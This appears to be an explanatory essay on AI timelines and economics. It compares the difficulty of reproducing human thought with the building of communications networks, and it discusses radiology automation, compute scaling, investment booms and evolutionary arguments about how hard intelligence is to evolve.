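# How hard human-level cognition is to reproduce, and what that means for forecasts of AI's pace

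## What "human-level" and "hard" mean in a forecast

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a capable person. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. A timeline usually spreads probability over years, giving, for example, a 10 per cent chance by one date and an even chance by a later one. It depends on a judgement about how hard human-level AI is to build, meaning the resources needed to match human performance. The more resources someone thinks are needed, the later they will expect human-level AI, and the slower they will probably expect its effect on the economy to be.

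As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are agents that plan and carry out jobs with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have proved famous open conjectures, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. But a system that excels at one hard task can still fail at an easier one.

### Copying, matching and replacing

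In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training as radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he allowed that it might take ten (quoted in Inside Story). The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in the decade since, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). Whether Hinton was wrong depends on whether he was forecasting how well deep learning would read scans or how many radiologists would still be working.

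A machine could reach a diagnosis from an image by the same reasoning a radiologist uses. The errors that today's image-reading systems make suggest that they do not work this way. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a human would not. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by the researcher Deena Mousa, describes a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image. Humans also err, on an estimated 3 to 5 per cent of diagnostic images, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

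Matching a radiologist's performance is a different target, because only the results count. Machines reached it quickly on narrow tasks. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. Broader tasks are harder. Most of the models that Mousa surveyed in 2025 looked for one finding in one type of image, and a tool's performance could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Newer tools are broader, including one from the company Aidoc that drafts a whole report from the image. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 cases that Aidoc released in November 2026. That evidence comes from the tool's maker, and the tool is still investigational.

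Replacing radiologists is harder still, because reading images is only part of their job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching. (One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home with almost no patient contact, so the share may be higher today.) If the 36 per cent figure is right and a machine did all of that work for free, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56 times, as many cases. A 56 per cent rise in demand would then keep them all employed. Demand has risen that much before. Scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals switched from film to digital images.

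In practice, AI does not do all the image reading either. Langlotz writes in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow a department down, because someone has to sort the true alarms from the false ones. American malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. There are limited exceptions. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara won European certification in September for breast-screening reports that no radiologist checks, but only for normal exams.

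In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans distinguishes Hinton's forecast about the diagnostic task, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training doctors, much of which was not. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis. That seems a fair defence, since he was roughly right about AI matching that narrow skill, although he was badly wrong about the job as a whole.

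Forecasters set different thresholds for human-level AI, most commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its charter, OpenAI describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

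Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts a great deal. In an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the later survey, the even-odds date was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two questions should get similar answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, interpret the second date as including deployment. But the 2017 question was only about what people could build, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the framing.

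### Training, running and testing a model

Most leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. For a language model, training begins with an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Running the finished model is called inference. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per question but gives better results on hard ones.

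The unit of computation here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. By the usual count, as in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token. Training takes about 6, with about 2 used to make a prediction and 4 to correct the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the public internet holds roughly 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text. Training a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) weights on that much text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. The largest real training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

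FLOP is a quantity of computation, and FLOP per second is a speed; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens them to a stock and a flow. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so 10,000 such chips at full speed would train the example model in about a week. Once trained, the model needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token radiology report, which one chip can perform in a fifth of a second. This gap between the computation needed to train a model and to use it is a large part of why some economists take AI so seriously. A hospital has to wait years for each new radiologist, but an extra copy of a trained model needs only the computation to run it.

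Scaling means improving models by using more of everything: more weights, more data, more computation. Researchers have found that the gains follow a regular curve, roughly

error = k × C⁻ᵃ

where C is the training computation and k and a are constants that they fit to past results. If a were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the error by 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by another 11 per cent. Such curves have held while models grew a millionfold. Bengio and colleagues stress that they are observed regularities with no guarantee behind them, and that the "error" is a technical measure, which need not track usefulness. OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though its improvements fitted the curve.

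To measure usefulness more directly, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed tasks and scoring for comparing systems. CheXNet's win over the radiologists was a benchmark result. Scores can mislead when the test questions have leaked into the training data, or when the test is tidier than the real work. The second problem also affects human scores. Mousa cites a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, in which accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with accuracy on live patients.

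### Four senses of "hard"

When someone calls human thought hard to reproduce, they may mean that it takes a great deal of computation. This kind of difficulty is the easiest to turn into a date. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a goal that needs 1,000 times today's computation is 4.3 years away, and one that needs a million times is 8.6 years away. Two forecasters who disagree by a factor of a thousand about the computation needed would therefore give dates only about 4.3 years apart, as long as there is enough money, chips and electricity to sustain that growth.

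They may instead mean that training data is scarce. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public text some time between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, developers can get around this by having the model propose solutions and training it on the ones a computer verifies as correct. Where answers are difficult to check, as in strategic planning, errors can build up from one round of training to the next. Radiology has a milder data shortage. Developers want scans on which experts agree, so they have plenty of common, clear cases but few unusual ones.

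A third possibility is that nobody has yet had the necessary ideas. Small ideas arrive fairly steadily, and by Bengio and colleagues' figures they cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Larger ones are unpredictable. Language models used to be poor at adding large numbers, then improved sharply, without a larger model, when people prompted them to work step by step. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks today's language models lack a working model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that fixing this will take a different design. If he is right, extrapolating computation gives the wrong date. Nobody can count undiscovered ideas, so honest forecasters probably have the most room to disagree about this possibility.

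Finally, some things can be learned only by testing in the real world. Early software for spotting breast cancer did well in controlled trials, and American regulators approved it in 1998. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors ordered 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. More computation or a better algorithm would not have revealed this in advance, because the problem was partly how doctors behaved when using the software.

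Algorithms, computation, data and trials can partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm needs less computation, and developers can use computation to generate data. Trials are the hardest to speed up, because researchers have to wait for results such as a patient's outcome.

### From difficulty to growth

In a forecast about AI and the economy, the difficulty of reproducing thought determines when a capable system first exists. Growth changes only after diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms and households, including the reorganisation it requires. The gap between the first system and wide use varies a lot by trade. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs three to five further years for approval, integration and training.

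Economists usually look for the effect at the end of the chain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They find its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital earns 35 per cent of income and labour the rest. Growth in capital and labour then accounts for 1.05 + 0.65 = 1.7 percentage points of output growth. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which economists credit mainly to better technology and organisation.

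People can agree about one step in this chain and disagree about the next. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Sarma and colleagues place him in a camp that also expects it to spread fast. Shah and colleagues lean the same way but more cautiously, calling both powerful AI by 2030 and a runaway acceleration of growth "plausible". In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast a later arrival, with a median date around 2050, but for AI that might speed up economic growth tenfold. She has since moved her dates earlier.

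The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, come closest to the view that capability will arrive early but change will be slow. Their argument for slow diffusion does not commit them to early capability, but it would still hold if capability came early. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to expecting late capability and slow change. His doubts are about how far present methods can go, and slow economic change follows mainly because there would be less to adopt.

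The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the later links barely matter, because the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can cover the full range of human ability. On this view, if AI can do every job better than a person, it will end up doing every job, including any new ones it creates. The argument's weak point is its assumption that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. Radiology shows how long law, insurance and habit can delay that, and even if the assumption eventually holds, it doesn't give the date a forecast needs. But the radiology record comes from tools that did one part of the job. A system that could do all of it, and could also prepare the safety evidence and retrain the staff, might spread much faster, though no past case shows how much faster.

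## Building a communications network compared with reproducing thought

Arguments about AI often cite the telegraph, the telephone and the internet as precedents, because they too began as expensive novelties and went on to change how people live and work. A sceptic can use the same precedents to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. The people who built those networks knew how they worked and could specify what they had to do, which was to reproduce at one end the signal sent from the other. Nobody can specify thought in that way, so on the sceptic's argument AI should take longer than the networks did.

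An optimist can use the same history to argue the reverse, that AI should enter people's lives faster than communications networks did. A telephone network was of little use until someone had dug the trenches, bought the telephones and persuaded other people to join. AI reaches people over existing networks, and a developer can copy a trained model like any other file.

The sceptic and the optimist could both be right, because the sceptic is talking about how long a technology takes to invent and the optimist about how long it takes to spread.

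### What the network builders knew

The Atlantic telegraph cable is an awkward case for anyone who thinks network builders understood what they were building. By the 1850s telegraphs worked well over land, and the American businessman Cyrus Field raised money for a cable of about 2,000 miles between Ireland and Newfoundland. In 1855 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published a theory of how signals would travel along such a cable. An undersea cable stores electric charge as well as carrying it, so a sharp pulse at one end arrives at the other as a slow swell. Thomson found that the voltage obeys the same equation as heat spreading along a metal bar:

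∂V/∂t = (1/RC) × ∂²V/∂x²

Here V is the voltage, t is time and x is the distance along the cable. R is the cable's resistance per mile, and C is its capacitance per mile, meaning how much charge each mile stores. The delay therefore grows with R × C × L², where L is the cable's length. The cable that crossed the English Channel in 1851 was about 25 miles long. An Atlantic cable of the same design would be 80 times as long, so its signals would take 80², or 6,400, times as long to arrive. Thomson proposed thicker copper, thicker insulation and a receiver sensitive enough to detect the faint beginning of each signal.

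Wildman Whitehouse, the cable company's electrician and a surgeon by training, thought Thomson was wrong and reported experiments that he said disproved the squared term. The company used a thin copper core and finished laying the cable in August 1858. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took about 16 hours to transmit. Whitehouse tried to force signals through with around 2,000 volts, and the cable failed within weeks. An official inquiry blamed careless manufacture and handling as well as the high voltage. The successful 1866 cable had a copper core nearly three times as heavy.

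The builders could specify exactly what the cable should do, but they disagreed about how it worked, and the man in charge of the voltage misunderstood it. The specification was still useful because everyone could see that the 1858 cable had failed, and Thomson could calculate what to change.

The internet's engineers had a sound technical principle before they knew how people would use the network. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, in 1969. It used packet switching, in which computers break a message into small pieces, send them separately and reassemble them at the other end. The engineers meant the network mainly for sharing distant computers, and *The Growth of the Internet* describes their surprise when email drove its early popularity. Users also had to type commands and know the name of the machine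 they wanted, until Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web in 1990 and the Mosaic browser in 1993 made the internet easier to use.

The internet took until 2000 to reach some 50 million Americans, by the count in TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025). That was 31 years after the ARPANET's first link. Much of the delay had practical causes unrelated to the principle behind the network. The last restrictions on commercial traffic ended only in 1995, according to *History of the Internet*. Only about 40 per cent of American homes had a personal computer in 1997. A National Academies report describes how most homes and small businesses long relied on slow modems over ordinary telephone lines.

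A clear specification does not guarantee that a technology will arrive soon. According to Campbell-Kelly's *The Internet* (2014), the novelist H. G. Wells campaigned in the 1930s for a World Encyclopedia covering all knowledge, but failed because publishers balked at the cost. In the late 1990s, telecoms engineers were excited about an "All Optical Network", which would have carried signals as light from end to end. Nobody has built one, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), and the internet grew without it.

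The sceptic has been right in one respect, since reproducing thought has taken longer than building a communications network. Researchers named artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s, more than a decade before the ARPANET, but it reached a mass public only with ChatGPT in late 2022, more than 20 years after the internet did. Forecasters can't infer from this how much longer the remaining work will take.

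### Examples and a score instead of a specification

The sceptic is also right that nobody can specify thought. For decades many AI researchers tried something close to this by writing out the rules of reasoning by hand, and the results were brittle. Machine learning avoids the problem because training requires examples and a score, but no specification. CheXNet learned to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays, without any account of how a radiologist recognises it. People often can't explain their own skills, which makes it hard to write rules for them but is a much smaller obstacle to learning from examples.

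The method has since moved from labels to whole tasks. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar tells the economist Paul Krugman that AI companies first trained models on huge amounts of human writing, then on jobs such as producing a working piece of software, with a reward for success. Azhar also says that nobody has a good theory of how to build these systems, and compares the process to growing something in a petri dish. If that's right, AI developers have built working systems while knowing less about them than Whitehouse knew about his cable.

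AI models are less reliable than products built to a specification. An engineer can check such a product against its specification line by line, but a model's developer can only test the model on samples. Azhar notes that a new release is often better than the last one at most things and worse at a few. His own AI agent, which he compares to a good but temperamental graduate student, breaks every four or five days.

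Some work is also much easier to score than other work. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), George Lee, who helps run the bank's in-house research institute, says that coding is probably the best application for AI because it is "a verifiable domain", and that repeating its success elsewhere may be harder. That leaves the sceptic with the narrower and seemingly much more defensible claim that thought is hard to reproduce where nobody can score it.

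A specification also lets builders measure how much work remains, which matters a lot for forecasting. The crew laying the 1866 cable knew each day how many miles of ocean they had left, whereas AI developers have no such number. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates for human-level AI, but not to expect late ones, since there might be little work left.

### Reaching people

The speed of adoption so far supports the optimists. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by 2023. Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53 per cent adoption within three years of its first widely available product, well ahead of the personal computer and the internet at the same age. City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* reports that ChatGPT reached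 around a billion monthly users within four years, compared with roughly 70 million for the internet over a similar period.

These figures mostly measure the advantage AI had in arriving after the internet, which is what the optimist's argument predicts. They don't show that AI is more useful than the internet was. Someone who wanted to go online in 1996 had to buy a computer and pay for a connection, whereas someone who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already had both, and the basic version was free.

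Copying an AI system also costs little, but the copies still need chips and electricity to run. AI companies therefore have to build data centres, much as a network company has to dig trenches for its cables, although data centres are built in a few places instead of in every street.

### Network effects, and Krugman's forecast

A network effect exists when each new user makes a product more valuable to existing users. A single telephone is useless, but n telephones can connect n(n − 1)/2 pairs of callers, which is close to n²/2 when n is large. Metcalfe's law, named after the network engineer Robert Metcalfe, therefore holds that a network's value grows roughly in proportion to n².

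Metcalfe's law probably overstates how fast a network's value grows. Kling, in *The Last Inch and Metcalfe's Law*, relays the economist Hal Varian's objection that the law treats every extra member as equally valuable to everyone else. Most people care a great deal about a few contacts and very little about the rest. In 2006 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and two colleagues proposed a lower estimate. If someone's most valuable contact is worth 1 unit to them, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then with n members those fractions add up to about log n (the natural logarithm), and the whole network is worth about n log n. When a network grows from 1 million to 100 million members, its value rises 10,000-fold under Metcalfe's law but only about 133-fold under the lower estimate.

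A communications network grows slowly at first, because its first members get little from it, and later becomes hard to leave. AI mostly lacks both features. A tool that drafts radiology reports is as useful to the first hospital that buys it as to the thousandth. When Azhar found that a new version of Anthropic's model Claude flattered him too much, he switched back to ChatGPT. Switching telephone networks is harder if all your friends are on the old one and the two don't connect.

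One partial exception is that customers' spending pays for more computation, which is used to build better models, which attract more customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes this loop. But the loop is an advantage of size, and a customer benefits from the better model without needing to know or contact other customers.

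Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, made one of the most famous bad forecasts about the internet. He predicted that its growth would "slow drastically" once the flaw in Metcalfe's law became apparent, which was that "most people have nothing to say to each other". He added that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet's economic impact had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

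Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He was right that this is a flaw in Metcalfe's law, which values a network in proportion to the square of its membership, but the slowdown he expected did not follow. Even if the value of a network with n members grows only as n log n, it still rises faster than membership. People also went online to read, shop and watch things, and for those purposes it hardly matters whether two strangers have anything to say to each other.

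The economic half of Krugman's forecast has held up much better than its reputation suggests, though his own verdict on it has shifted. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2014), he said he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT" and had been wrong to doubt that a productivity boom was coming. Replying to critics 25 years after the forecast, he again admitted that he had been wrong about the internet petering out. But he had also looked at growth in American labour productivity and total factor productivity over 25-year periods, and found no great boom after the internet's rise, only a modest, short bump between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. He concluded that, judging by these figures, the technology's sceptics had been right.

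Krugman doubts that the gains missing from official figures are any larger now than in the past. The figures miss much of what the internet gives people, such as free music and video, but they also did not directly count the infants whom better sanitation saved. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), he calls AI "certainly not a passing fad" but says nobody knows how it will affect the economy, and he lists the early end of the internet-era boom among the precedents worth studying.

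The internet shows that a technology can reach nearly everyone and still add little to measured growth, so ChatGPT's billion users are not enough reason to expect large productivity gains from AI. But the internet mainly moved information, and people still had to do the thinking. If AI does a large share of the thinking, the internet may be a poor guide to its effect on growth.

### Was the internet cheaper?

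In June 2024 Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, made the best-known comparison between the economics of AI and those of the internet, in an interview that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes at length. *Gen AI*, the Goldman Sachs report that carried the interview, put planned spending on AI at about $1 trillion. Covello argued that AI would have to solve very complex problems to earn that back, and that it had not been designed to do so. He said the internet was a cheap replacement for expensive things from the first day, as with email and online shopping, while AI was an expensive replacement for cheap labour. Goldman Sachs had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. Covello also came about as close as any prominent sceptic has to saying that thought is harder to reproduce than a communications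 network is to build. He struggled to believe that AI would ever achieve the "cognitive reasoning" to replace or substantially augment human interactions.

The point about cost was true of 1995, but Covello was starting the clock late. The internet was cheap for its first ordinary users because telephone companies had already strung wires to their homes and the American government had spent decades paying for the research. AI's costs were also falling quickly. If better algorithms alone cut the computation for a given task by a factor of two to six each year, the range that Bengio and colleagues give, and prices followed, a sixfold cost disadvantage would disappear in somewhere between one year and two years and seven months. (Newer systems often use far more computation per task, so a customer's bill may not fall with the price.)

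In the June 2026 conversation with Lee, Covello said he had been wrong about how quickly consumers would take up AI. He had also expected the big cloud companies to cut spending if their shares lagged, but they raised it. He said the technology had made "incredible progress", but he was at least as sceptical about the economics as before, because companies had spent so much more and most of the profit had gone to chipmakers. In a research note the month before, he wrote that "model capability is not what's holding back successful enterprise use cases", and blamed badly organised company data and the cost of using top models for simple jobs.

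So Covello has largely given up his argument about how hard thought is to reproduce and kept his argument about who makes money from AI. Good evidence supports the argument he kept. Azhar spoke to executives from about 30 finance businesses in New York, and none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point from AI. All planned to spend more the next year.

Jeffrey Funk, a technology writer and fellow at the Walter Bradley Center, compared revenues instead. In a September 2024 Mind Matters article, *No, the AI Bubble is Nothing Like the Dotcom Bubble*, he cited $286 billion in online commerce for 2000, or about $500 billion in 2024 dollars, and said generative AI was earning "a few billions". Funk concluded that the early internet had a rapidly growing market, while AI had hardly any market.

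The comparison was lopsided in two ways. The figure for 2000 included the price of the goods, so a $400 flight counted as $400 of online commerce even though the website had only sold the ticket, while AI revenue is what people pay for the AI itself. Also, 2000 was seven years after the Mosaic browser was released, whereas Funk was writing less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

Still, the figures he gave for AI were fair at the time, and they have changed greatly since. You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They also cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. Lee says cloud computing companies took 15 years or more to reach the revenue that AI model companies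 reached in about three.

The two companies' totals aren't strictly comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own cut. But Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing support the general picture. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, roughly 1,200 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had slowed and that the company was making an operating loss again.

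So AI now has a market, but it has not yet passed Funk's test. He cited estimates that the industry needed $500 billion to $600 billion a year to justify its spending on chips, and that spending has since grown.

### AI as infrastructure

That spending has turned a software business into one of the largest construction projects in the world. The big cloud companies' capital spending, on lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, rose 70 per cent in 2025 to roughly $400 billion, according to Goldman Sachs estimates in Fortune (2026). City AM expects more than $700 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) notes that analysts had consistently underestimated AI spending. Lee now expects the total to reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion.

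Computing capacity has been growing faster than spending. If spending rises by a factor of 1.7 a year, it explains only part of the fivefold yearly growth in the computation used to train the largest models. The remaining factor of about three must come from other sources, such as chips that do more per dollar, longer training runs and companies putting a larger share of their hardware into a single model. Azhar says customers still want more AI than the industry can supply.

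The natural parallel is the fibre-optic boom. According to IEEE ComSoc, American telecoms companies spent over $100 billion laying fibre across the country between 1998 and 2000 because they expected internet traffic to grow explosively. Traffic grew, but far too slowly to fill the cables. According to City AM, the industry was using less than 3 per cent of its capacity at the peak of the boom. Telecoms became the hardest-hit sector in the crash that followed.

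City AM argues that AI is different because customers commit to more than 90 per cent of new data centre capacity before construction starts. This is a real difference, but it depends on customers being able to keep their commitments. According to an article in The Register that Tsai quotes, Anthropic alone has promised to buy nearly a trillion dollars' worth of computing, about 30 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Azhar estimates that AI revenue roughly covers the depreciation on the past year's investment, but that it will have to keep doubling to cover what companies have promised to spend next. He thinks the quality of the financing has worsened, but is not yet as poor as it was before earlier crashes.

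If an AI crash comes, it may leave less behind than the telecom crash did. Fibre lasts for decades, and cables laid by companies that went bankrupt later carried streaming video. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, though the buildings and power connections would last longer.

### When investors lose and the technology works

History gives little support for treating a crash as proof that a technology has failed. Krugman's *Technology Bubbles* (2025) describes Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, in which enthusiasts were right that railways would transform the economy, but many investors still lost most of their money. American railways had busts later in the century, partly because companies had laid track to places with no towns. By 1900, Azhar says, railway shares made up 60 per cent of the American stock market's value. The technology had not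 failed in the fibre crash either, since the cables worked well.

The 1858 Atlantic cable was a technical failure. Investors lost money because it didn't work, and only a different design would have made it work. A similar failure in AI would be models that stop improving however much computation developers give them, or that can't be trusted with real jobs even after years of effort, and a fall in share prices isn't evidence of either.

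Warnings about an AI bubble often mix financial problems with doubts about the technology. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, lists four signs that the boom has peaked: cash shortages at AI companies, a looming price war, trouble in private lending, and a mixture of inflation and stagnation. All four could occur even if the technology works, and a price war would even help AI spread by making it cheaper for users. Only Storm's further claim, that AI's productivity gains will disappoint even without those problems, is about what the technology can do.

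A financial crash could still delay human-level AI, because computation costs money. If a crash cut the growth in training computation from fivefold to twofold a year, a goal that needs 1,000 times today's computation would be ten years away instead of 4.3, although better algorithms might make up some of the difference. Covello thinks that if the cloud companies pull back, their spending will slow slightly rather than collapse.

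## What the evolution of intelligence says about its difficulty

Nobody can specify thought, but one process has produced human thought without a specification. Evolution works through random mutation and natural selection, with no plan. Some philosophers and technologists have concluded that people, who can plan, should manage the same thing fairly soon. In its simplest form the argument is:

1. Evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence.
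2. Engineers can do at least as well as a blind process.
3. So engineers can probably build human-level AI before long.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who also noticed that machines often struggle with what people find easy, had made this argument by 1976. He compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers published a similar argument in 2010.

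Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument also requires that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. If evolution needed extraordinary luck, engineers who did only as well as evolution would need it too.

The premise about engineers is also less certain than it looks. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard to produce by evolution but fairly easy for modern civilisation. People have theory and foresight, while evolution has enormous populations and a great deal of time. But engineers still can't build a machine that grows from an egg, so they don't outperform evolution at everything. Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper bound on difficulty, though the bound is useful only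 if that success didn't take unusual luck. If it didn't, the same task should be no harder for engineers, and probably much easier.

### What every observer finds

Several animals evolved sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth would probably have none, so its presence is evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however hard that was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for someone to observe anything limit what they can observe.

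Two hypothetical universes each have a trillion planets with life. In the easy universe, intelligence evolves on one in ten of those planets, which gives 100 billion civilisations. In the hard universe, it evolves on one in a billion, which gives 1,000. Every civilisation in either universe will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to live in either universe. If they picked a living planet at random and found intelligence there, the odds would move to 100 million to one in favour of the easy universe, because 1/10 is 100 million times 1/1,000,000,000. But Earth wasn't picked at random, and every civilisation finds intelligence in its own past, whichever universe it is in. On this reasoning, the odds stay even. Shulman and Bostrom use a more extreme hard case, in which intelligence arises on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰,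 and the problem is the same.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Whether the odds should really stay even depends on a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules.

The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves part of. The self-indication assumption is that they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because they themselves exist.

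The rules give different answers in a simple case. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A person who wakes in one of these rooms and uses only self-sampling thinks heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone in the reference class is in a room either way. If they then learn that their room number is between 1 and 10, they should be about 99 per cent confident of heads, because everyone would have such a number after heads, but only one person in a hundred would after tails. A person who also accepts self-indication starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that their room number is between 1 and 10 moves them to even odds.

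Self-sampling from the class of civilisations leaves the odds between the two universes even. Self-indication multiplies each universe's probability by its number of civilisations, which favours the easy universe by 100 million to one. These are the same odds we would get if Earth had been picked at random, and they would supply the missing premise.

Self-indication may support the evolutionary argument too strongly. In the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ case, Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured "hard" by a trillion trillion to one. The same rule makes anyone who gives some chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like them certain that it does. These seem like good reasons not to let a forecast of AI depend on self-indication. Self-sampling also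 has a weakness, because its answer can change with the choice of reference class.

Even the self-indication assumption doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would find that theirs took billions of years to evolve, as humans do, and an older civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans appeared.

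Whitmire objects to the selection effect itself, which the physicist Brandon Carter had applied to the origin of life. As *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises the objection, scientists should judge the probability of life on Earth as it stood before life appeared, not after. Life's appearance would then count as evidence that it starts easily. But this treats Earth as if it had been singled out in advance, which is the assumption in dispute.

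### Octopuses, crows and apes

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on self-indication can look for facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee, such as whether anything like intelligence evolved in other branches of life. The effect guarantees only that observers will find that intelligence evolved once, among their own ancestors.

Intelligence evolved independently in several lineages on Earth, a pattern biologists call convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into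 a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This repeated evolution suggests that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain didn't take extraordinary luck.

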